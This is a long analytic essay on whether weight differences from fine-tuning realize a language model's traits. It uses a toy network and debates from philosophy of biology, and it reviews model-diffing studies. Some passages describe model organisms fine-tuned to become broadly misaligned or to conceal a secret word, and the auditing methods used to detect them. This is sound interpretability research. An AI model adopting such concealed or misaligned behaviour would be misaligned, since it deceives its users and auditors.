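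A *control model* goes through the same training without the trait. For example, researchers could keep the dialogues' topics, length and format but make the replies neutral. Subtracting the control removes the changes that both rounds of training produce, but some of those changes may contribute to the trait. Suppose that training on dialogues of any kind raises w in the toy network from 2 to 2.5, and only training on agreeable dialogues raises v to 3. The trained model is then (2.5, 3) and scores 7.5, the control is (2.5, 0) and scores 0, and their difference is (0, 3). Adding this difference to the base model (2, 0) gives a score of only 6. The missing 1.5 points came from the rise in w, which the subtraction removed because the control had it too.

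Two training runs also rarely end at the same weights, even with similar data, because the random order of the examples affects the result. Subtracting one network from the other therefore leaves some noise in the difference. And if the control training changes the behaviour itself, the control is no longer neutral.

Another option is a model trained to have the opposite trait. Subtracting it would cancel much of what the two sets of dialogues share. But Sun and colleagues' disagreeable model scored 3.36 points below the agreeable one, and 2.91 of those points came from the disagreeable model's training, so the difference would mostly reflect changes in that model.

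Finally, one can subtract an untrained network. If all its weights are zero, the difference is the complete trained model, so it suffices for the trait. But a defender of the weight difference who chooses this comparison must give up the claim that anything less than the whole network realizes the trait. Real training starts from small random weights, not zeros. (The usual algorithm could not train the toy network from (0, 0), because changing either weight alone has no effect on the score.) Subtracting those random weights leaves everything the network learned, including grammar and chemistry.

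### The argument from history

The base model has one advantage over the other candidates for comparison, because training actually started from it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) appeal to this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* when they explain why auditors should compare models. They write that problematic behaviours usually come from fine-tuning, and conclude that these behaviours "live in the difference between the two models" and not in either model alone.

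The inference assumes that whatever a change introduces is located in the change. Suppose Alice starts with the network (2, 0) and raises v to 3, while Ben starts with (0, 3) and raises w to 2. Both networks are now (2, 3), but Alice's differs from its ancestor by (0, 3) and Ben's by (2, 0). If the difference from the ancestor realizes the trait, then v realizes it in Alice's network and w realizes it in Ben's, even though the two networks are identical.

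This is hard to believe. If Alice and Ben exchanged files, neither would notice. The networks give the same answers to every input, and they would respond the same way to further training with the same data and settings. On the standard view, a realizer consists of intrinsic states, and the two networks have the same intrinsic states. So they must have the same realizer, and the difference from the ancestor can't be the realizer in both cases.

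A defender might answer that history matters to what a part is for, but a realizer of a trait has to actually produce the trait, not just be for producing it. On one well-known view, a heart is for pumping blood rather than for making a thumping noise because pumping helped earlier hearts' owners survive. Similarly, we could say that v is for producing the trait in Alice's network because she chose its value for that purpose. This seems a reasonable way to talk about purposes, but a malformed heart is also for pumping blood, even if it can't pump any.

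A model's training history also doesn't determine which earlier network to compare it with. Training produces a new network at every step, so a language model has a very long series of predecessors, going back to one with random weights. The base model is the one somebody saved before the next round of training began. If the two rounds had run as one, with the same steps in the same order, the final weights would be the same, but there would be no obvious base model to subtract.

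The argument from history works for a causal question. If a developer wants to know whether last month's training made a model flatter its users, the right reference is the model from before that training, because the question is about what the training changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues may need no more than this, since they aim to find out what fine-tuning did. But the trained model has the behaviour by itself, and would keep it if someone deleted every copy of the earlier model.

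### Traces of the training data

Even when the base model is the reference, the difference contains more than the trait. The most detailed evidence is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which covers 33 *model organisms*, networks that researchers have given a known peculiarity so that they can study it.

Twenty of them had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 °F. Six had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, which had made them misaligned on other subjects too. Another six concealed a word in a guessing game, and one had come to love cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The underlying models had 1 to 32 billion weights.

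The researchers ran each model organism and its base model on 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the activation difference at each position. They interpreted the averages with a tool that translates activations into related tokens. At the most revealing position, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers also added a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With this addition, the cat-loving model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

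To test how informative these results are, the researchers gave them to their automated investigator, an AI agent based on GPT-5. Another model graded the agent's guesses about the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject (grade 2 or better) for 91 percent of the organisms and reached grade 4 for 30 percent. An agent without the results reached those grades for only 39 percent and 1 percent, even with fifty questions.

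For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers also tried subtracting the raw pretrained model's activations instead of those of the chat model that the fine-tuning had started from. The difference then included the effects of the whole chat training. The traces became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. At least in these cases, the difference still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

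However, when they compared three raw pretrained models directly with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. They concluded that such traces seem specific to training on narrow data. A set of dialogues that all display one personality trait is also fairly narrow, so personality vectors may well contain similar traces, but the study did not include any such vectors.

One might think that the trace simply is the trait, or part of it. The researchers tested what it does by running the trained model and the base model side by side on the same text. At the middle layer they replaced the trained model's activation with

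h′ = P h(reference) + (I − P) h(trained),

where P keeps only the component along the average difference and I − P keeps the rest. This undoes the trace and leaves everything else alone at that layer. In all three models they tested, the trained model then became worse at predicting the documents it had trained on. In two of the three it became *better* at predicting ordinary text. (The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced arbitrary directions.)

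We would expect this from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a network can improve its predictions by treating cakes as a more likely topic in every context, which makes it worse at predicting text about anything else. This bias causally affects the network's outputs, but it isn't the belief that cakes should bake at 450 °F.

When the misaligned models were trained again with unrelated conversations mixed in, the trace became weaker but didn't disappear, and the share of misaligned answers hardly changed. That share varied far more between kinds of advice than between pure and mixed training. The results for false facts were less clear, because in a small Llama model the mixing that weakened the traces also weakened the false beliefs. Still, the results for the misaligned models show that the most readable part of the activation difference can shrink a good deal while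 the trait stays nearly as strong.

One method may reveal a trace that another misses. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that two networks give to each possible next token. At every position in a sample of ordinary text, they listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised the most, then identified the tokens that appeared on the most lists. They tested this on models that had been trained to hold false beliefs about cakes, using up to twice as much ordinary text as text about cakes. At every ratio, they found more relevant tokens this way than by averaging activation differences.

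Many of the tokens that Kocher and colleagues found had nothing to do with what the models were supposed to learn. One group was almost entirely fragments of all-caps words from the headings of the synthetic documents. Mixing more web text into the training often raised the scores of pornographic words. The researchers suspect that the base model's earlier training had suppressed such words and that the web text brought them back. If so, these words appear in the difference partly because of how the base model, which served as the reference, had been trained.

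They also examined a model with the persona of someone who loves mathematics. The word "matemática" was among the most strongly boosted tokens in 84.6 percent of the positions they checked, and most of the other top tokens were words for mathematics in various languages. This is good evidence that the training concerned mathematics. But a persona with a different trait, hatred of mathematics, might well have produced a similar list.

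The text researchers use to compare the networks also matters. Kocher and colleagues studied a model with 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards. Comparing networks on ordinary English web text revealed words related to some of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Only multilingual text revealed the names of colours, which were related to a belief about answers in Spanish. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who studied models that conceal a word, got the most informative activation differences from positions before the user's prompt. Because a language model reads from left to right, activations at those positions can't depend on what the user writes. A trace of the training data, like a trait, can therefore be present whatever the user asks, so researchers can't distinguish the two by persistence alone.

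### Checking the verdict with another reference

Anyone who makes a claim about a difference should therefore name the reference. "These weights carry the model's agreeableness" leaves out the reference, just as "the town is 40 kilometres away" leaves out the starting point. A complete version would be "compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the changes in these weights account for the model's higher score for agreeableness". Naming the exact version of a model also helps, since "pre-trained" can refer to a raw pretrained model or, as in Sun and colleagues' paper, to a chat model.

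The next step is to check whether the conclusion holds with a different reference. For a personality vector, researchers could train a control on the same dialogues with neutral replies, subtract it as well, and see whether the same layers or units stand out. With adapters, this takes about as much compute as the first round of training. If the conclusion changes, the original claim may still be true relative to the first reference. But it is then a claim about how two networks differ, and it gives no reason to say that these weights carry the trait in the trained model by itself.

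The same check applies to methods that look for interpretable directions in the activations rather than for individual weights. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, train a program to describe the activations of two networks with one common dictionary of directions. Each entry i has a version for the base model, with length b, and a version for the fine-tuned model, with length f. They then compute

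R = b / (b + f).

A value near 0.5 means both networks use the direction about equally, and a value near 0 means the direction is specific to the fine-tuned model. Whether a direction counts as shared or specific depends on the base model. A direction for apologizing might look new compared with a raw pretrained model but shared compared with a chat model.

As well as relying on the label, Kassem and colleagues add the directions they find to the base model's activations to test whether it already had the ability. If a direction produces the behaviour there too, the fine-tuning probably made the network use something it already had.

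The second reference has to differ from the first in the right places, or the check will be too easy to pass. Suppose comparing the trained toy network with (2, 0) led someone to conclude that v carries the trait. They then try (2, 1), which scores 2. The new difference is (0, 2), which seems to confirm the conclusion. But both references have w at 2, as the trained network does, so neither comparison could show that w matters. The same thing can happen with language models when all the references descend from the same pretrained network. Anything they all inherited from it that later training left unchanged drops out of every subtraction, even if the trait depends on it.

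## Whether changing the behaviour is enough

When researchers add a weight difference to a base model and a trait appears, they can reasonably say that the difference caused the change. But the new behaviour depends just as much on the base weights, which raises the question of why the trait should be attributed to the difference. Philosophers of biology have long debated a similar question about genes, which can't affect anything without a whole cell around them.

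### Causes and background conditions

If someone drops a burning cigarette in a forest and a fire starts, people say the cigarette caused the fire. Hardly anyone blames the oxygen, although the fire needed it just as much. Farrell (2025), in *Causal selection in context*, quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who denied there could be any "scientific ground for the distinction between the cause of a phenomenon and its conditions".

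Most of the recent debate uses the *interventionist* theory of causation, on which X is a cause of Y if changing X, while holding other factors fixed at suitable values, would change Y. The cigarette and the oxygen both count as causes by this definition. We could call the cigarette the trigger and the oxygen part of the setting, but this only labels the distinction unless some general property makes a factor a trigger.

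Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, describes the same problem in genetics. Geneticists often focus on genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, even though an organism's traits depend on both. Critics defend the *causal parity thesis*, which says that these causes are on a par and that the preference for genes reflects a bias. The corresponding thesis about networks is that the base weights and the weight difference are equally causes of the trait, and that researchers single out the difference only because they are interested in fine-tuning.

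### Causes that actually vary

Waters rejects parity because some causes actually vary and others don't. Baxter (2015), in *Engineering Novel Proteins with Orthogonal tRNA*, illustrates the idea with ten identical mousetraps, only one of which snaps. A passing mouse can explain why only that trap snapped. The tension in the spring contributes to the snap but can't explain the difference, because it is the same in all ten traps.

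Waters's own example comes from the fruit fly experiments of classical genetics. Many factors could have changed the flies' eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies in the experiment, and its variation fully explained the variation in colour. Waters calls such a gene the *actual difference-maker*. The other factors were only *potential* difference-makers, because they didn't vary but would have changed the colour if they had.

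Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, gives Waters's definition in full. X is *the* actual difference-maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y actually varies there, the causal relation holds under the conditions that occur there, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. The last condition has three parts:

- individuals with the same X have the same Y;
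- giving every individual the X of one of them would remove all the differences in Y;
- copying any separate factor from one individual to others would leave every Y as it was.

A factor that accounts for only some of the variation in Y is *an* actual difference-maker. Copying it from one individual to others changes Y in some of them but won't necessarily make Y the same in all of them.

We can apply this to the toy network, whose score is v × max(0, w). Suppose the population is the base model, with (w, v) = (2, 0) and a score of 0, and the trained model, with (w, v) = (2, 3) and a score of 6. Copying v from the trained model to the base model makes both score 6, and copying it from the base model to the trained model makes both score 0. Copying w has no effect because it is 2 in both networks. So v is the actual difference-maker and w is only a potential one.

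Now suppose training changes both weights, taking the network from (1, 1) to (2, 3) and raising the score from 1 to 6. Copying only v from the trained model to the base model gives (1, 3), which scores 3. Copying only w gives (2, 1), which scores 2. Each weight is therefore *an* actual difference-maker, but only the two together, taken as one factor, fully account for the difference in score.

The same reasoning applies to a language model and its base model if both receive the same prompts and run with the same settings. The two networks differ only in their weights, so the weight difference as a whole must account for any difference in their behaviour. A small part of it may be enough, but researchers have to copy that part alone and run the network to find out. This causal conclusion is very secure, but it is also easy to reach, because it holds for any two networks with the same architecture,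 whether or not one was derived from the other.

### Does choosing the population choose the cause?

An obvious objection to Waters is that people choose which population to study, so their interests still decide what counts as the cause. Waters replies that our interests influence which effect we ask about, but what caused that effect doesn't depend on them.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs the reply roughly as follows:

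1. Once we specify an actual difference in a population, the world settles what the actual difference-maker is.
2. Specifying an actual difference in a population amounts only to specifying an effect.
3. Our interests help to specify the effect, but this doesn't make the identification of its cause depend on our interests.
4. Therefore, the world settles whether a cause is an actual difference-maker.

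Waters adds that the distinction between actual and potential difference-makers often matches the one between causes and background conditions. If so, parity often fails.

Northcott accepts all of this except the second premise. Suppose a fly's eye colour also depends on whether a certain protein is available later in its development. The protein is as much a cause of eye colour as the gene, and it is left out only because every fly in the experiment had it. So whoever chose these flies chose an effect and also limited the values that the possible causes could take, which helped to decide which cause would count.

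The toy network supports Northcott. The actual difference-maker is v if we compare (2, 3) with (2, 0), but w if we compare it with (0, 3), even though the scores to be explained are 0 and 6 in both cases. The weight difference depended on the reference model in the same way. A defender of Waters could say that these are two different effects because they involve different pairs of networks. But then specifying the effect includes specifying which weights differ, as Northcott says.

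The choice of population can still be reasonable. Northcott grants that scientists may be justified in focusing on the gene, and once they have chosen a population, the answer no longer depends on their interests.

Farrell suspects that interests have a deeper influence. The philosopher Lauren Ross holds that scientists choose their aims and the world then determines which causes serve those aims. Farrell objects that the aims themselves depend on which causes existing research methods are good at finding. This may well be true of neural networks. Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers have many networks that share a base model and differ in their fine-tuning, but few that share their fine-tuning and differ in their pretraining. If pretraining were cheaper than fine-tuning, people might say that pretraining gives a model its manners.

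Technology can also turn a potential difference-maker into an actual one. A cell builds proteins from amino acids, and *transfer RNA* (tRNA) brings the right amino acid for each three-letter "word" of the genetic message. Waters treats tRNA as a potential difference-maker because how it matches words to amino acids hardly ever varies. But Baxter describes how Peter Schultz and his colleagues first used engineered tRNA in 2000 to put an unnatural amino acid at a chosen place in a protein in living cells. In a population that contains both engineered and ordinary cells, tRNA is an actual difference-maker, even though the ordinary cells make their proteins exactly as they did before.

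Weber also objects that Waters's account gives no answer when nothing varies. Immature red blood cells make only hemoglobin, so in a population of such cells no gene is an actual difference-maker for which protein a cell makes. Yet biologists describe the role of genes in these cells as they do in any others. Weber also cites Matthaei and Nirenberg's experiment, an early step in cracking the genetic code, in which a cell extract received a single artificial RNA. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* replies that this is no real counterexample, because genes often vary in populations outside the laboratory. But this reply only widens the population, and someone still has to decide how far to widen it.

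Waters can also reply that if all cells were like immature red blood cells, nobody would give genes a special role. That is a fair point about what an explanation should mention, but it doesn't apply to realizers, because a model would still be agreeable if there were no other model to compare it with.

### Dividing up the credit

A defender of the weight difference might make the weaker claim that it contributes most of the trait and the base model contributes a little.

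Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explains when it makes sense to divide a result into shares due to each cause. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But this doesn't work if one man only makes the mortar and his partner only sets the bricks, since comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be absurd. It would be just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes and how many to his environment.

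Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives a case from physics in which we can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because each force has its own law and we can calculate the two separately. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction, the total is 4, and gravity is responsible for three quarters of it.

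The toy network is more like the bricks and mortar. The table shows what happens when training takes it from (1, 1) to (2, 3).

| Weights changed | Network (w, v) | Score | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Only w | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Only v | (1, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Both | (2, 3) | 6 | 5 |

Changing w alone adds 1 and changing v alone adds 2, but changing both adds 5. The remaining 2 points belong to neither weight. Write Δw and Δv for the two changes, and w and v for the weights before training. As long as w stays positive, the gain is

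v × Δw + w × Δv + Δw × Δv = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

The last term is zero unless both weights change. If a training run changes w first, the score rises by 1 and then by 4, so v seems to account for most of the gain. If it changes v first, the score rises by 2 and then by 3, so w seems to account for most of it.

We could average over the two orders, which gives 2 points to w and 3 to v. Economists use such a rule, the Shapley value, to divide the profits of a joint venture. It may be a fair way to pay a bricklayer and a mortar mixer, but it doesn't show that one of them built 60 percent of the wall. Similarly, nothing in the network corresponds to an equal split of the extra 2 points.

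Dividing the score between the base model and the weight difference doesn't work either. The base model (1, 1) scores 1 alone and the difference (1, 2) scores 2 alone, but their sum scores 6, so 3 of the 6 points appear only when the two are combined. Crediting the difference with 5 points gives it all 3 of these, while crediting it with only the 2 points it scores alone gives it none.

Lewontin explains that geneticists try to avoid the problem by asking how much of the *variation* in height within a population goes with variation in genes, instead of how much of one person's height comes from genes. The usual method, analysis of variance, compares the average heights of people with different genes and of people in different environments, and assigns the variation not accounted for by these averages to a separate term for the interaction between genes and environment.

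But the answer depends on who is in the population. To see this, take four toy networks that combine two values of w with two values of v:

| Values in the population | Variance due to w | Variance due to v | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| w is 1 or 2, v is 1 or 3 | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| w is 1 or 2, v is 2 or 3 | 71% | 26% | 3% |

In the first population v seems more than twice as important as w, and in the second it seems less than half as important. Yet every network multiplies w by v in the same way. We have only replaced the networks that had v at 1 with networks that have it at 2.

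Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation may not reduce the total. The four scores in the first population are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and their variance is 3.5. Fixing w at 2 removes the variation in w, but it leaves only the scores 2 and 6, so the total variance rises to 4.

In a separate article, Northcott extends this critique and argues that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of the strength of causes. The critique also applies to weight differences. If a hundred adapters share one base model, the adapters account for all the variation in agreeableness among the resulting networks, but it does not follow that the base model has little to do with their agreeableness.

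Lewontin recommends studying the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For the toy network, this is the multiplication table for w and v. It shows how the score depends on both weights, so there is no need to divide the score between them.

### Switches and dials

Even if we can't measure shares, we may be able to rank causes by the kind of control they give. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) discusses the *specificity* of causal relationships, using a radio as one example. The on/off switch affects whether you hear a station, but the tuning dial lets you choose which one. A cause is specific, like the dial, if it has many possible states that lead to many different effects, each state always has the same effect, and few states share an effect.

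By this standard, DNA seems to be a better candidate than most other parts of the cell for what determines a protein. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* compares it with RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. You can choose a protein's sequence by changing the DNA, but tampering with the enzyme only affects whether the cell makes protein and how fast.

A defender of the weight difference can make the same argument. Sun and colleagues added ten personality vectors to one base model and got models with different personalities. The strength λ can also be varied to control the score, since adding λ times (0, 3) to the toy network (2, 0) gives a score of 6λ. This kind of control is better evidence than a single rise in a score, particularly because even random changes to the weights can sometimes improve a model.

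However, the base weights are just as specific. A network runs on the sum of its base weights θ and the weight difference τ. Adding d to τ gives θ + (τ + d), and adding d to θ gives (θ + d) + τ, which is the same list of numbers. So any change to the difference has exactly the same effect as the same change to the base weights. An adapter is less specific than the base weights, because the product of two thin matrices can't take every value that a full matrix can.

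Weber finds a similar problem in the cell. Varying the tRNA while holding the genetic message fixed could in principle also produce a huge range of proteins, so specificity doesn't single out genes. He therefore counts only *biologically normal* interventions, which natural processes could also cause and which the organism would survive. He compares this with a student who fails a test after a night of drinking. She would have avoided the F if she hadn't drunk, or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but thinking about the drinking is more useful to her.

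Weber could appeal to what happens in nature without anyone's help, but a language model has no natural way of varying, so it is unclear what would count as a normal intervention on a network. Swapping adapters might qualify, since engineers do it all the time and seldom edit base weights by hand, but that standard would depend on engineers' habits.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, propose to measure specificity by how much information we gain about the effect when we set the cause. They show that this amount isn't well defined until we assign a probability to each state of the cause. Suppose w is 2 and v is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each setting of v gives a different score, so setting v provides 2 bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions with even odds. If v is 0 in 99 percent of cases and 3 in the rest,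 setting it provides only about 0.08 bits. If w is 0, the score is always 0 and setting v provides no information, just as the tuning dial does nothing while the radio is off.

### From making a difference to realizing a trait

If a weight difference is the actual difference-maker and is also very specific, does it follow that it realizes the trait?

Some would say that making a difference to a trait is never enough to realize it. Their best argument is that the training data make a difference too. The ten sets of dialogues that Sun and colleagues used actually varied, and different dialogues produced different personalities. The dialogues are specific causes of the traits, yet nobody thinks that they realize a model's extraversion. The model would stay extraverted if someone deleted them after training. A realizer has to be there for as long as the trait is, and it has to guarantee the trait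 rather than merely cause it. Most philosophers who write about realization do treat it as a non-causal relation of this kind. They were not writing about weight differences, though, so the conclusion about networks extends their view.

Work on higher-level causes also suggests that a difference-maker need not be a realizer. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that the difference-maker for an effect may be a higher-level property rather than the physical state that realizes it. Suppose an agreeable model advises a user to apologize to a neighbour. If it had not been agreeable, it would probably have given different advice. But if it had not had exactly these weights, it would most likely have had slightly different ones, and it would still have been agreeable and given the same advice. So the difference-maker for the advice is its agreeableness, not its exact weights. Woodward's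 idea of *proportionality*, which concerns whether we describe a cause with irrelevant detail, supports the same conclusion. These tests are controversial. Franklin-Hall argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016) that the interventionist theory either can't justify preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. Ross reports in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* Sober's view that how much detail to include is a matter of taste.

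A defender of the weight difference can reply that the changed weights, unlike the training data, are inside the network and still affect its behaviour. On this view, the difference is the core realizer *because* it is the actual difference-maker. Every weight in the total realizer is necessary, so some further fact has to single out the core, and what actually varies is a better basis than a researcher's arbitrary choice. Wilson already allows that the core depends partly on the questions we ask. If we ask why the trained model is more agreeable than its base model, even Northcott would agree that the answer is a matter of fact.

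Being the actual difference-maker is not enough to be the core realizer, because the deleted inhibitory weight described earlier is the actual difference-maker but produces nothing. Defenders would also have to show that the changed weights produce the behaviour in the trained model, and once they had shown that, they would no longer need the comparison with the base model.

The comparison also makes the core realizer depend on things outside the network. In the earlier pair, (2, 0) and (2, 3), only the weight v varies. If someone elsewhere builds the network (1, 3), which scores 3, and we add it to the population, w becomes an actual difference-maker too. It would be very strange if this changed the core realizer inside (2, 3). Defenders can reply that v is the core realizer only relative to the original pair, but then they are claiming little more than that v explains why those two networks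 differ.

Waters argues that actual difference-makers are causes, not that they are realizers, and combining his account with Wilson's takes an extra step. In work on language models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues' argument from history is closest to this position, but they use it as a reason to compare models and don't offer a theory of realization.

A more modest proposal is that the difference realizes only the *change* in the trait. When a gas warms up, its molecules speed up, and it seems natural to say that the speeding-up realizes the warming. Likewise, the change in a network's weights might realize the increase in its agreeableness, while the complete set of weights realizes how agreeable it is. This fits what researchers measure when they compare scores before and after training. It also respects Lewontin's distinction between a deviation from the average and the trait value itself.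 But he was criticizing a statistical method, and the proposal about realization goes beyond anything he defends and has no established literature behind it.

The proposal is right to separate the change from the trait, but the weight difference doesn't guarantee the change either. Adding (1, 2) to the network (1, 1) raises the score from 1 to 6, a gain of 5. Adding it to (2, 3) raises the score from 6 to 15, a gain of 9. The effect of a small difference also depends on the starting network. Adding (0.01, 0.02) raises the score of (1, 1) by about 0.03 and that of (2, 3) by about 0.07.

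The proposal would work for a network in which contributions add up. If two connections lead straight to the output and the score is the sum of their weights, adding 1 to the first weight and 2 to the second raises the score by 3, whatever the weights were before. But language models have many layers, and what a later layer does depends on what the earlier layers pass to it.

Proponents could answer that a change is an event with a beginning and an end. The event in which the weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 3) does guarantee that the score goes from 1 to 6, which avoids the problem. But the event includes more than the weight difference. "Three kilometres north" describes how far and in which direction someone walked, but not where she started or ended up. The weight difference (1, 2) also leaves out the starting point, which the base model has to supply. So Sun and colleagues' agreeable vector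 could at most realize a rise in agreeableness, and only together with the Llama model they started from.

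## What the original network contributes

Suppose that training makes a chat model answer every question like a pirate. Training may have *installed* the pirate talk, meaning the network couldn't produce it before, or *elicited* it, meaning the network could already produce it and now does so unasked. If training installed the trait, the weight difference carries its content, but if training elicited it, most of the content was already in the base weights and the difference only triggers it.

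One clue to what the original network contributes is whether the change made by training depends on the input. If the base model can already talk like a pirate, the same change for every input may be enough. If it has to learn a new rule, training presumably has to change how it processes different inputs in different ways. In a preprint, Gröger and colleagues tested this idea in a series of experiments.

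### Splitting what an adapter adds

An adapter adds a vector to the output of each weight matrix it modifies. Write ΔW for the weight difference at that matrix, z(x) for the activations that the matrix receives on input x, and μ for the average of these activations over many inputs. Then

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ).

The first term, the *shared component*, is the same for every input. The second, the *input-specific component*, averages to zero. The split is exact for any adapter.

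For example, if a single connection's weight rises by 0.5 and the connection receives activations of 8, 10 and 12 on three inputs, the adapter adds 4, 5 and 6. The average activation is 10, so the shared component is 5, and the input-specific component is −1, 0 and 1. Researchers often measure the size of such a signal by its average square. The average square is 25 for the shared component and about 25.7 for the whole signal, so the shared component makes up 97 percent.

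In the adapters that Gröger and colleagues trained, the shared component made up 89 percent on average, which is not strong evidence for a constant push. In the example, any other weight change would also give 97 percent, because the figure depends only on how closely the activations cluster around 10. Real activations cluster too, and even adapters with random weights, which have learned nothing, moved different inputs in similar directions. On a set of standard tasks, the cosine between the change on one input and the average change (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.84 for random adapters and 0.91 for trained ones. We can therefore infer little about what the shared component does from its size.

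### Keeping one component and removing the other

The researchers ran the adapted networks with only one component at a time to find out what each component does. They used 18 models with up to 27 billion weights, and trained adapters for 17 tasks and 9 behaviours. The tasks, such as answering science questions or identifying the topic of a news article, have right answers. Four of the behaviours are traits in a broad sense: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points. Three are *transformations*, such as repeating the input or returning its last word. The other two are *maps*, a letter cipher and a lookup table, with arbitrary rules that the networks could learn only from the new training data.

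For each partial adapter they calculated how much of the full adapter's gain it kept:

share kept = (score with one component − base score) / (score with the full adapter − base score).

If the base model scores 10, the full adapter 60 and the shared component alone 54, the share kept is 44/50, or 88 percent.

| What the adapter was trained for | Gain kept with only the shared component | Gain kept with the shared component removed |
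|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

Most of these trait scores measure how many words an answer shares with a model answer, which is a crude way to detect a trait such as talking like a pirate. The contrast was even sharper when the researchers used a language identifier to check whether answers were in French. The median share kept was 99 percent with only the shared component and 16 percent without it.

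The researchers made the training data for each trait by instructing the base model to display it, for example by answering in French or as a pirate. They then trained the adapter to reproduce those answers without the instruction. The base model could therefore display all four traits on request before the training began. The experiment shows how an adapter turns something a network does on request into something it does by default, but it can't show how often training on other people's text, such as the dialogues that Sun and colleagues used, installs something new.

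Some evidence comes from answers that the base model didn't write. For French, German and Spanish, the researchers also trained constant vectors on translations by a separate program. Mixing such a vector with one trained on the model's own answers kept nearly all of the gain in every proportion they tried. The two kinds of training data apparently led to much the same solution.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

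The two shares add up to 121 percent on the traits and 146 percent on the tasks. Totals can exceed 100 percent because the components need not supply separate portions of the gain, since behaviour often has a threshold. Suppose a model switches to French once some internal signal exceeds 1, and the shared component supplies 1.2 while the rest supplies 1.1. Either is enough to cause the switch, so each keeps 100 percent of the gain and the shares add up to 200 percent.

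If every answer were either a success or a failure, and the shared component succeeded on 88 of 100 prompts and the remaining part on 33, then both would succeed on at least 21 of the same prompts and be redundant there.

The shares can also total less than 100 percent. When training took the toy network from (1, 1) to (2, 3), changing one weight alone gave 1 of the 5 points gained and changing the other alone gave 2, so the shares totaled 60 percent. A total of exactly 100 percent, as for the maps, doesn't prove that each component contributes a separate share. The maps' total is an average of 117 percent for the cipher and 83 percent for the lookup table.

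Redundancy makes it hard to show that a component is necessary. If either of two components could produce an effect alone, removing one changes little, even if both were contributing. Suppose a researcher removes the shared component from an adapter and finds that 61 percent of the gain remains. The researcher might credit the component with the other 39 percent, while a colleague who keeps only that component would credit it with 85 percent. Neither figure measures how much the component contributes when the adapter is intact.

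The result also depends on how the researchers remove the component. The 61 percent comes from estimating the component at the last token of the prompt and subtracting it at every position. When they estimated one average at the last token and another over the earlier positions, and subtracted each only at the positions it came from, 84 percent of the gain on the tasks remained. When they removed everything that pointed in the shared direction, 75 percent remained.

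Given the base model, the shared component is often sufficient but not strictly necessary. It can still be an INUS condition, because it is a necessary part of one sufficient combination (the base model plus the shared component), even if another combination is sufficient without it. Nothing else in the network can substitute for the whole weight difference, since removing all of it restores the base model. But this follows from subtraction alone, and doesn't show whether a quite different change, or just an instruction in the prompt, would produce the same behaviour.

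### One constant vector per layer

If the shared component produces most of the effect, it should be possible to train a constant shift in the activations directly. Gröger and colleagues froze the base model and trained one vector for each layer, which the network adds to its activations at every position, whatever the input. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, this means training about 43,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for an ordinary adapter.

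On the 17 tasks, the constant vectors reached an average accuracy of 0.746, the adapters 0.745 and the base models 0.620. The vectors and adapters also tended to solve the same problems. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other typically got 82 percent right as well, compared with 51 percent expected by chance. In a separate comparison on the four traits, both methods raised the score by 0.57.

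Adding the same vector to a network's activations can have different effects on different questions. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x), and x is −1 for one question and −5 for another. The unit outputs 0 for both. If we add 3 to x, it outputs max(0, 2) = 2 for the first and max(0, −2) = 0 for the second. This difference must come from the base model, because the added amount was the same. When adding a constant vector is enough to produce the trait, the frozen base model computes everything that distinguishes the answer to one question from the answer to another.

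Wang, Engels and colleagues had found a similar pattern earlier, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They trained the model Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options, or the safer one, without ever labelling the options as risky or safe. Models trained to choose the riskier option can afterwards describe themselves as risk-takers, although nothing in the training data says so. This kind of inference from the training examples to what they imply is called *out-of-context reasoning*.

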